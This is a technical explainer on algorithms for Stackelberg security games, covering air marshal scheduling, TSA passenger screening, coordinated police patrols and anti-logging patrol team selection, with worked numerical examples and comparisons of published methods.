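| Flights | Largest share covered | Best conceivable payoff | Loss from having no marshals |
|---|---|---|---|
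| 300 | 17% | −5.7 | at most 76% |
| 900 | 5.6% | −7.6 | at most 32% |
| 3,500 | 1.4% | −8.9 | at most 12% |

At 3,500 flights, a method that assigned no marshals would score within 12% of the optimum and might even match it. If the tours were random sets of five flights, about 24% of the flights would not be in any tour, and some of these would almost certainly have a payoff of −10. The attacker could strike one of them however the marshals were assigned.

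A more useful measure is the share of the marshals' possible benefit that the method loses. At 300 flights, a 19% loss on a payoff of −5.7 is about 1.1, or about a quarter of the possible improvement of 4.3 over having no marshals. At 900 flights, the same calculation gives about 16%. Both figures are minimums, because the lost share would be larger if the real optimum were below the best conceivable payoff. They therefore don't show whether the share falls as the number of flights grows.

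The approximation should also improve as the number of flights grows, because the same ten marshals clash less often when they spread out over more flights. If they spread evenly, a marshal's tour would overlap with those of about 0.75 other marshals at 300 flights, 0.25 at 900 and 0.06 at 3,500. But the program concentrates coverage on the valuable flights, so clashes would be more common than this.

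But a service with 3,500 flights to protect would have more than ten marshals. In these tests, Jain and colleagues' deployment-to-saturation ratio falls as flights are added, so the larger games also have the thinnest protection. A fairer test would add marshals along with flights. If marshals cover about 5% of flights, as the Cato researchers estimate, the 900-flight games are the closest match, and the 3,500-flight result mainly shows that the program runs fast enough.

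Sinha and colleagues don't report a bound on the loss at 3,500 flights, though they could have computed one without an exact solver. The first step of their method computes $z$, a payoff no schedule can beat, so the loss is at most the difference between $z$ and the lottery's payoff.

### Stopping an exact solver early

The company that ran the marshal software in 2018 used column generation and stopped it before it finished. The advantage over drawing and repairing is that an interrupted run can come with a limit on its error. This limit is the gap between the lottery's worst-case loss and the loss of the defender's best response to the attacker's mixture. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAP-DO* that the limit holds however the lottery was made, so a defender can also use it to check a lottery made by drawing and repairing.

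Suppose the attacker in the four-flight example strikes each flight with probability 1/4. Any joint schedule allowed under the strict rules covers at most two flights, so the defender loses at least 5.5 on average. The repaired lottery also loses 5.5, so it is optimal. The linear program's bound of −1 would not have shown this, because it leaves a gap of 4.5.

Bounding a schedule's gap from optimal requires computing one exact best response, which is NP-hard in general. If the integer-programming solver runs out of time, its bound on the best possible answer still gives a valid but wider gap. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds gives no bound on the gap. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025), which plans anti-poaching patrols, uses such a limit to save time.

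Sinha and colleagues' results support early stopping more strongly than their conclusions do. If the benchmark at 900 flights was an unfinished run, an hour of column generation produced a better lottery than a few seconds of drawing and repairing. An hour is a short time to spend computing a schedule that covers a week. Drawing and repairing makes more sense when the solver can't find a useful schedule in the time available, or when a change to the flight list requires a new schedule immediately.

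The two approaches could also be combined, with the repaired joint schedules as the starting list for column generation. Column generation would first find the best weights for these schedules and then add new ones until time ran out. The defender would have a usable lottery within seconds and a better one later. Sinha and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Learning where to start

CAP-DO uses machine learning to choose the starting list. It is designed for a defender who solves many similar games, such as an airport whose threat estimates change from day to day. A model trained on solved games ranks both players' possible actions, and a double-oracle search starts from the 50 highest-ranked actions for each player. It then adds exact best responses until the gap is at most 5% of a payoff scale. A poor ranking slows the search but can't make the program accept a larger gap.

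The tests used an inspection game in which the defender checks three of up to 40 targets and the attacker strikes three. With 40 targets and at most three rounds of additions, CAP-DO reached the required gap in 90.7% of games, compared with 52.7% for a hand-written starting rule. With ten rounds, it succeeded in every game. Preparing the training data took almost five minutes, and Wang and colleagues say a defender with only one game to solve may not save enough time to make up for this.

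Checking both players was important. In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues accepted lotteries after checking only the attacker's best response. With the simpler of their two ranking models, 36% of those lotteries were not good enough.

CAP-DO can find a best response by trying every action because its three inspections are interchangeable and each player has only 9,880 possible actions. Air marshals are not interchangeable, and they have more possible schedules. Even if a model generated good starting schedules, the algorithm would still have to solve the integer program in every round.

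Other methods learn the best response. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes a double-oracle method for cyber defence that uses reinforcement learning (trial and error) to train a neural network to respond to the opponent's current mixture. Double oracle is certain to reach an equilibrium only if the best responses are exact. A trained network may miss an improvement that exists, so the gap above is no longer a guarantee.

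*Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (2025) deals with police and a fugitive on a road network. Its medium-sized games have up to 22,500 defender actions. This number grows much like the number of joint schedules, since adding a second police unit with 150 options multiplies the total by 150. However, the games tested are still very different from the marshals' problem.

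### Learning from regret

Regret matching is a different way to solve a zero-sum game, using many simulated rounds of play. After each round, each player adds up how much better each action would have done than the actions played, and then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to these regrets. The players' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium, although their behaviour may keep changing from round to round. *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (2025) warns that learning in zero-sum games can fail to converge.

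The standard approach would require the defender to store one regret for every joint marshal schedule, and Sinha and colleagues rule it out for this reason. Letting only the attacker learn, as in the greedy method for zero-sum games, avoids the storage, but the defender must then compute a best response in every round. Xu cites earlier work showing that the result is nearly optimal if those responses are nearly optimal, so the method still includes the NP-hard step.

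Methods that learn a compressed strategy for a whole team avoid storing all the regrets. *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that one family of these methods, which includes CFR-MIX, is not guaranteed to come near the equilibrium.

Krever and colleagues tested three versions of regret matching, along with double oracle, on games closer to the marshals' problem. One game models ranger patrols from three bases in Cameroon's Lobéké National Park, and another models police patrols from five stations among 23 sites in Manhattan's Chinatown. Patrols start and end at a base, much as marshals' tours start and end at a home city, and the format allows each guard a separate list of schedules. But the tests don't isolate the effect of unlike guards, and they leave different patrol roles for later work.

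All four methods converged faster on these games than on random ones. An exact solver for games that are not zero-sum was slower on them. It took 838 seconds to solve the Chinatown game with realistic target values, 116 seconds with random values, and 1.6 seconds when the schedules were random too. Sinha and colleagues' random marshal games could therefore be easier or harder than real ones, depending on the method.

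*Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (McCann and Dahan, 2025) shows how to compute an exact equilibrium in polynomial time, without learning, for inspectors who differ in how reliably they detect contraband. Each inspector checks one location, so the model has no tours and avoids the overlaps that make marshal schedules hard to compute.

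## What if resources differ in effectiveness or cost?

In the air marshal games, any marshal on board stops any attack, so marshals differ only in which tours they can fly. Forest patrols, police units and airport scanners also differ in how often they succeed and how much they cost. These differences change what a coverage probability means and sometimes make it useless.

### Two units of different strength

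Suppose one unit stops an attack with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5. They guard two targets worth 10 and 6 to the attacker, one unit at each, and the game is zero-sum. The defender only has to decide how often the stronger unit goes to the first target:

| Stronger unit at the first target | Expected loss at the first target | Expected loss at the second target | Loss when the attacker picks the better one |
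|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Never | 5 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Half the time | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| With probability 0.6875 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

If the stronger unit is at the first target with probability $p$, the expected loss is $5-4p$ at the first target and $0.6+2.4p$ at the second. These losses are equal at $p=0.6875$.

A defender who assumes both units have the average success rate of 0.7 sees no difference between the two assignments. Choosing by coin toss gives a loss of 3, a third more than necessary. Choosing by habit could be worse, because the weaker unit might go to the first target every day.

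Coverage probabilities can't distinguish these plans, because both targets have a unit every day in all four. The defender needs a separate probability $c_{\omega,t}$ for each unit $\omega$ and target $t$. If $e_\omega$ is the unit's success rate, the chance of stopping an attack on $t$ is

$$x_t=\sum_\omega e_\omega\,c_{\omega,t}.$$

The problem is still linear. If each unit guards one target and no target gets two units, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that a lottery over assignments can produce the coverage probabilities. The game is therefore still easy to solve when resources differ only in effectiveness.

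### Two units at the same target

The formula fails when units can share a target. If they succeed or fail independently, an attacker gets through only by getting past both, so the chance of stopping the attack is

$$1-(1-e_1)(1-e_2)=e_1+e_2-e_1e_2.$$

For the two units above, this is 0.95, while adding their success rates would give 1.4. The last term applies only on days when both units are there, so the defender has to know how often that happens. Suppose each unit spends half its time at a target:

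| How the units divide their time | Chance of stopping an attack there |
|---|---|
| They alternate | 0.70 |
| They choose independently | 0.59 |
| They always go together | 0.475 |

Each unit's own probability is 0.5 in every row, so a linear program with only those probabilities can't calculate the protection.

Column generation still works because it uses complete joint schedules. The defender computes in advance the probability that each joint schedule stops an attack on each target, and this probability replaces the 0 or 1 in the master program. The master program stays linear, but the best-response problem becomes harder.

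Suppose three units have success rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and two targets have equal weight. The best assignment puts the third unit at one target and the first two at the other, so an attack on either target gets through with probability 0.2. In general, the best division would split the units into two groups whose failure rates multiply to the same number, but deciding whether such a division exists is NP-hard. The greedy method still gets at least half of the best total, because each extra unit at a target adds less than it would add alone.

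The formula also assumes that the units fail independently. If two patrols each succeed with probability 0.7, the probability that at least one succeeds is then 0.91. If both fail for the same reason, such as fog, the second patrol adds nothing.

### Activities that an attacker can avoid

How well an activity protects a target can also depend on the method of attack. *GUARDS*, by Pita, Tambe and colleagues, describes a program for assigning TSA staff at more than 400 US airports to activities such as perimeter patrols, cargo screening and employee screening. An area can have several activities at once, so it is not simply covered or uncovered.

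Suppose an area could be protected by passenger screening, luggage screening or perimeter patrol, but has staff for only one. In a model with a single threat that each activity made less likely to succeed, the defender would always run the most effective activity. If that were passenger screening, an attacker who knew this could use a suitcase bomb.

GUARDS instead generates a threat for each combination of activities that an attacker might try to avoid, and lowers the attacker's payoff for each activity avoided. This gives the defender a reason to randomize as well as to add activities. An airport can have $10^{13}$ or more combinations of activities, so GUARDS solves a compressed version of the game. When the paper appeared, the TSA was testing GUARDS at one undisclosed airport.

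### Screening passengers with teams of machines

The TSA has also worked with researchers on passenger screening. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) introduced threat screening games for a TSA initiative that would vary screening by passenger and flight. The TSA screens about 800 million passengers a year, and each one takes up screening capacity even though almost none are attackers.

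In the model, each passenger belongs to a category defined by a risk level and a flight. The TSA sets the risk level from information such as flight history and whether the passenger has passed a background check. An attacker chooses a flight, a time and a method of attack, but can't choose a risk level. The defender knows only how likely an attacker is to have each level.

Machines such as X-ray scanners and metal detectors can each process a limited number of passengers per time window. A team is a combination of machines that one passenger goes through. If category $c$ has $N_c$ passengers and team $t$ screens $n_{c,t}$ of them on average, the chance of detecting attack method $m$ is

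$$x_{c,m}=\sum_t E_{t,m}\,\frac{n_{c,t}}{N_c},$$

where $E_{t,m}$ is the team's detection rate for that method. This is linear even though the machines work together, because each team has its own detection rate, which the defender supplies in advance.

The difficulty now comes from machines that belong to several teams. Suppose there are three identical-looking passengers and three machines, each of which can screen one passenger in a time window. Any two machines form a team, which catches an attacker with probability 0.9. Passengers without a team get a document check that catches nobody.

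A linear program can assign an average of half a passenger to each of the three teams. This fills every machine to capacity and gives a detection rate of $0.9\times1.5/3=0.45$. But any two teams share a machine, so only one passenger can go through a team in each window, and the achievable rate is at most 0.3. These conflicts between teams form an odd cycle, the same kind of structure that caused ERASER-C's errors.

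The error matters less with more passengers. If each machine could screen 101 passengers, the linear program would give 151.5 team screenings, while the true maximum would be 151.

### The marginal-guided algorithm

For these games, Brown and colleagues prove that every solution of the linear program can be implemented if and only if the limits form a bihierarchy, meaning they split into two families with no partial overlaps within either. The limits on passengers form one such family, but the limits on machines usually don't form the other, because the same team can use several machines.

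The marginal-guided algorithm (MGA) changes the machine limits to remove overlaps like the one in this example from the paper. Nine passengers must pass through two machines that can each take six. On average, the linear program sends 3 through the first machine only, 2.8 through both and 3.2 through the second only. The two limits overlap because both count the passengers who use both machines.

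MGA can remove the overlap by reserving some of one machine's places for passengers who use both machines and the rest for passengers who use only that machine. No whole-number division of the second machine's six places fits the solution, in which 2.8 passengers use both machines and 3.2 use only the second. Three places for each group are too few for the 3.2, and two places for those who use both machines are too few for the 2.8. But dividing the first machine's places three and three preserves the solution.

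The full method works like this:

1. Solve the linear program without requiring whole passengers.
2. For each overlap, divide one machine's capacity in a way that keeps the solution, if possible. This always works if the number of passengers using both machines is whole, or if the machine has at least one spare place.
3. If neither condition holds, create two branches, one with that number rounded down and one with it rounded up.
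4. When no overlaps remain, solve the program again over all mixtures of the branches.

The result is always implementable. It is also optimal if step 3 never occurs, because the first solution is kept. Otherwise, the method may miss the best plan. Trying every possible division always finds the best plan but takes far too long.

Brown and colleagues tested MGA on random zero-sum games with five risk levels, five types of machine, ten teams and three attack methods, averaging over 30 games per setting. MGA's payoffs matched the linear program's upper bound even when it needed several branches. Column generation, which they stopped after 1,000 rounds, was orders of magnitude slower and gave worse payoffs. Column generation suits air marshal scheduling because an optimal lottery needs only a fairly small number of joint schedules, but a good screening lottery mixes far more assignments.

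The tests also compared ways of grouping passengers. Screening everyone alike, or by risk level alone, left some flights with too little protection while others had enough. Grouping by both risk level and flight gave the best payoff at every number of flights tested.

### From 110 flights to 280

MGA was still too slow for the largest airports. According to Sinha and colleagues, it could handle up to 110 flights an hour before reaching a one-hour time limit, but 220 flights an hour can leave Atlanta. They adapted the method of sampling and repairing assignments that they also used for air marshals.

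In their example, there are categories of 2, 5 and 10 passengers. The X-ray machine can take 7 passengers and the metal detector 15. Each cell in the table gives the number of passengers sent through the X-ray machine only, both machines and the metal detector only, in that order:

| | Category of 2 | Category of 5 | Category of 10 | Total on X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 0.5, 1.5, 0 | 1.5, 3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 9.5 | 7 |
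| After random rounding | 0, 2, 0 | 2, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 9 | 8 |
| After repair | 0, 2, 0 | 2, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 10 | 7 |

Comb sampling rounds the numbers within each category, so every passenger still has a team, but the X-ray machine now has one passenger too many. The repair moves one of its passengers to the metal detector, choosing from the largest category because changing one person's screening there alters the detection rate least. In rare cases in the tests, the repair couldn't give every passenger a team, and the program drew again.

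The tests used six risk levels, eight types of machine and 20 teams. With 110 flights, the approximation took about 10 seconds, and its average loss against MGA was at most 1.49% in any setting. It solved games with 280 flights in under 25 seconds, but there was no exact benchmark for games that large.

As with the marshals, the percentage depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. Catching the attacker was worth −1 to the defender, and the chart shows no payoff below −1.2. The actual payoff was therefore at most 0.2 below that of a certain catch, and a loss of 1.49% would be at least 9% of that gap. The payoff also depended on how the repair was done, and at 110 flights it was almost 35% worse when Sinha and colleagues took passengers from the smallest categories first.

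These methods assume a zero-sum game. Schlenker, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Get Me to My GATE On Time*, prove that without this assumption, solving the game is NP-hard even if the defender can assign fractions of passengers. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the items with the greatest total value that fit within a weight limit. Each item represents a possible type of attacker, who can choose between two flights. The defender can steer that attacker to the less harmful flight only by sending everyone in the attacker's passenger category on the other flight through the one effective machine. The number of passengers in that category is the item's weight, the machine's capacity is the weight limit, and the probability of that attacker type is the item's value.

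Schlenker and colleagues' program, GATE, handles such games by combining MGA with a search over the attackers' choices. Sinha and colleagues report that GATE lost more than 11% on zero-sum games and took thousands of seconds. They add that the TSA's planned application used the zero-sum version with MGA.

### Patrols that have to meet

Two units sometimes achieve more together than the formula for independent units predicts. For example, two officers can act at once where a lone officer may have to call for backup. *Efficiently Solving Joint Activity Based Security Games* (Shieh, Jain and colleagues, 2013) introduced two algorithms for SMART, a model of patrols that must coordinate their visits in time.

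With teamwork of this kind, the greedy method is no longer guaranteed to reach at least half the best total. Suppose a patrol stops an attack with probability 0.1 alone, and two patrols together stop it with probability 0.9. Patrol A can go to target X, with weight 10, or target Y, with weight 12, and patrol B can go only to X. If A chooses first and goes to Y, the total is $1.2+1=2.2$. If both go to X, it is 9. The guarantee holds only when a second patrol adds no more than it would alone, and here it adds eight times as much.

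Both SMART algorithms use branch and price, as ASPEN does. To generate patrols, they find a short route through all the targets, as in the travelling salesman problem, and use its order to limit the possible routes. They also rule out some attack targets using quick bounds from simpler games that keep only the most important scheduling rules.

SMART-O, the exact version, finds the optimal lottery. SMART-H, the faster heuristic version, plans one patrol at a time. After each patrol, it raises the reward for visiting the same targets at the same time, so that the next patrol has a reason to join. In the example above, this would still fail if A were planned first, because B can't reach Y.

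The researchers tried SMART-H's schedules in a full-scale exercise on one line of the Los Angeles Metro in May 2014, in which 80 officers in 14 teams patrolled ten stations. Security experts judged them better than schedules made by people. This is evidence that the schedules were practical and sensible, but weaker evidence that the model's success rates, which were estimates, were accurate.

Real patrols also run late and miss their meetings. *An extended study on addressing defender teamwork while accounting for uncertainty* (Shieh, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to teams that face such delays.

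### Choosing a team to stop illegal logging

In the games so far, the defender already has a team. Mc Carthy and colleagues ask which team to hire and how to use it. Their program, FORTIFY, plans patrols on roads and rivers in Madagascar, where loggers travel from villages to forests with rosewood and ebony.

The map is a network, and each patrol covers two or three connected stretches of road or river. Loggers get through a stretch only if they get past every patrol on it, and reach the forest only if they get through every stretch on their route. The chance of catching them on a route $A$ is therefore

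$$1-\prod_{e\in A}\ \prod_k(1-P_k)^{m_{k,e}},$$

where $P_k$ is the success rate of patrol type $k$ and $m_{k,e}$ is the number of such patrols on stretch $e$.

Suppose all the loggers have to cross one bridge, and the defender can hire the short police patrols (success rate 0.9, cost 8) and volunteer patrols (0.7, cost 5) from the earlier example. With a budget of 10, two volunteer patrols stop the loggers with probability 0.91, compared with 0.9 for one police patrol. With a budget of 16, two police patrols do better, with probability 0.99 compared with 0.973 for three volunteer patrols. The best mix of patrols depends on the budget and the map.

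Longer patrols cover three stretches instead of two, but their success rates fall to 0.8 for police and 0.6 for volunteers. Mc Carthy and colleagues prove that choosing the team is NP-hard even if a computer could find any team's value instantly, because the choice is a form of the knapsack problem. In practice, finding each team's value also requires solving a hard game.

FORTIFY avoids solving most of those games by starting with optimistic estimates:

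- The first estimate limits the loggers to a few routes and lets each patrol protect whole routes at once, with a generous success rate.
- The second keeps the limited routes but makes the patrols follow the real rules.
- The last solves the full game, using the double-oracle method to add useful patrols and routes.

The program always works next on the team with the highest current estimate. Once it has evaluated the top team in the full game, the team's value is exact and every other team's estimate is lower, so the top team must be the best.

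On random networks, FORTIFY was consistently faster than the simpler method of solving the game for each team in turn. On grid-shaped networks, it could handle budgets above 25, while the simpler method reached its three-hour limit. Removing the first estimate made FORTIFY almost as slow as the simpler method.

For the Madagascar test, experts helped to choose ten forest areas, worth 100 to 300 each, and 11 villages from which loggers might start. Average results over 20 runs included the following:

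| Budget | Running time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 minutes | 266 |
| 20 | 10.9 minutes | 239 |
| 30 | 29 minutes | 220 |
| 40 | 61 minutes | 204 |

Quadrupling the budget reduced the expected loss by only 23%. Choosing the team carefully mattered much more in some tests than in others. On the random networks with a budget of 25, a randomly chosen team that used up the budget did almost 300% worse than the best team. The gap can't be that large on the Madagascar map, because the loss can't exceed 300, the value of the most valuable forest. With a budget of 40, even a useless team could do at most 47% worse than the best one.

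### When each target has a price

A budget can cause errors even if every unit is equally effective. Suppose a defender can spend 3 a day, each unit costs 2, and there are three targets worth 6 each to the attacker. A coverage program requires only that the total expected cost be at most 3:

$$2c_1+2c_2+2c_3\le3.$$

It can therefore give each target coverage of 0.5, for an expected loss of 3. But the budget of 3 pays for only one whole unit a day, so the best equal coverage is 1/3 and the actual expected loss is 4. The earlier proof that coverage is always implementable required a whole number of guards, and this budget pays for one and a half.

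The answer changes if the limit of 3 a day applies only on average. The defender can then buy one unit on some days and two on others, and can reach coverage of 0.5. A scheduler needs to know whether the limit applies every day or over the whole year before choosing a method.

With equal costs, the defender can fix the daily version by rounding the number of units down to 1. When costs differ, that doesn't work, and the best-response problem becomes the knapsack problem. Suppose the budget is 10, target A costs 6 to protect and has weight 9, and targets B and C cost 5 each and have weight 7 each. A has the most weight per unit of cost, 1.5, but protecting it leaves too little for B or C. Protecting B and C instead uses the whole budget and gives a total weight of 14.

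Knapsack problems are among the easier NP-hard problems. If the costs are whole numbers, a computer can solve them by filling in a table with one row per target and one column for each possible amount spent. With 40 targets and a budget of 1,000, the table has about 40,000 entries. The problem becomes seriously difficult only when the budget is very large relative to the smallest unit in which costs are measured.

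*Novel valid inequalities and branch-and-price for Stackelberg security games* solves a game of this kind using complete joint schedules instead of coverage. Each joint schedule is a set of targets that the defender can afford to protect. The program finds useful sets by greedy pricing, with a rule that favours high value relative to cost.

Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues tested games with protection costs ranging from 1 to 100. The new program solved more of these games within an hour than the standard one did. On average, it solved the easiest 80% in under 170 seconds each, while the standard program needed up to 750 seconds. The best lotteries never used more sets than there were targets.

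The team also compared the program with Benders decomposition, which splits the problem differently and has to list every affordable set. Because 15 targets already have 32,768 subsets, the comparison used only 10 or 15 targets. The new program solved every game in under 105 seconds. Benders decomposition solved 80% of them in that time and needed up to 1,500 seconds to reach 95%.

Because the costs were so small, the knapsack step was probably easy, and most of the difficulty probably came from having several types of attacker. The budgets were generous, ranging from about one-sixth to five-sixths of the cost of protecting every target. Security games tend to be hardest in the middle of that range, so the problem might be faster to solve for a defender who can afford to protect only a few per cent of the targets.
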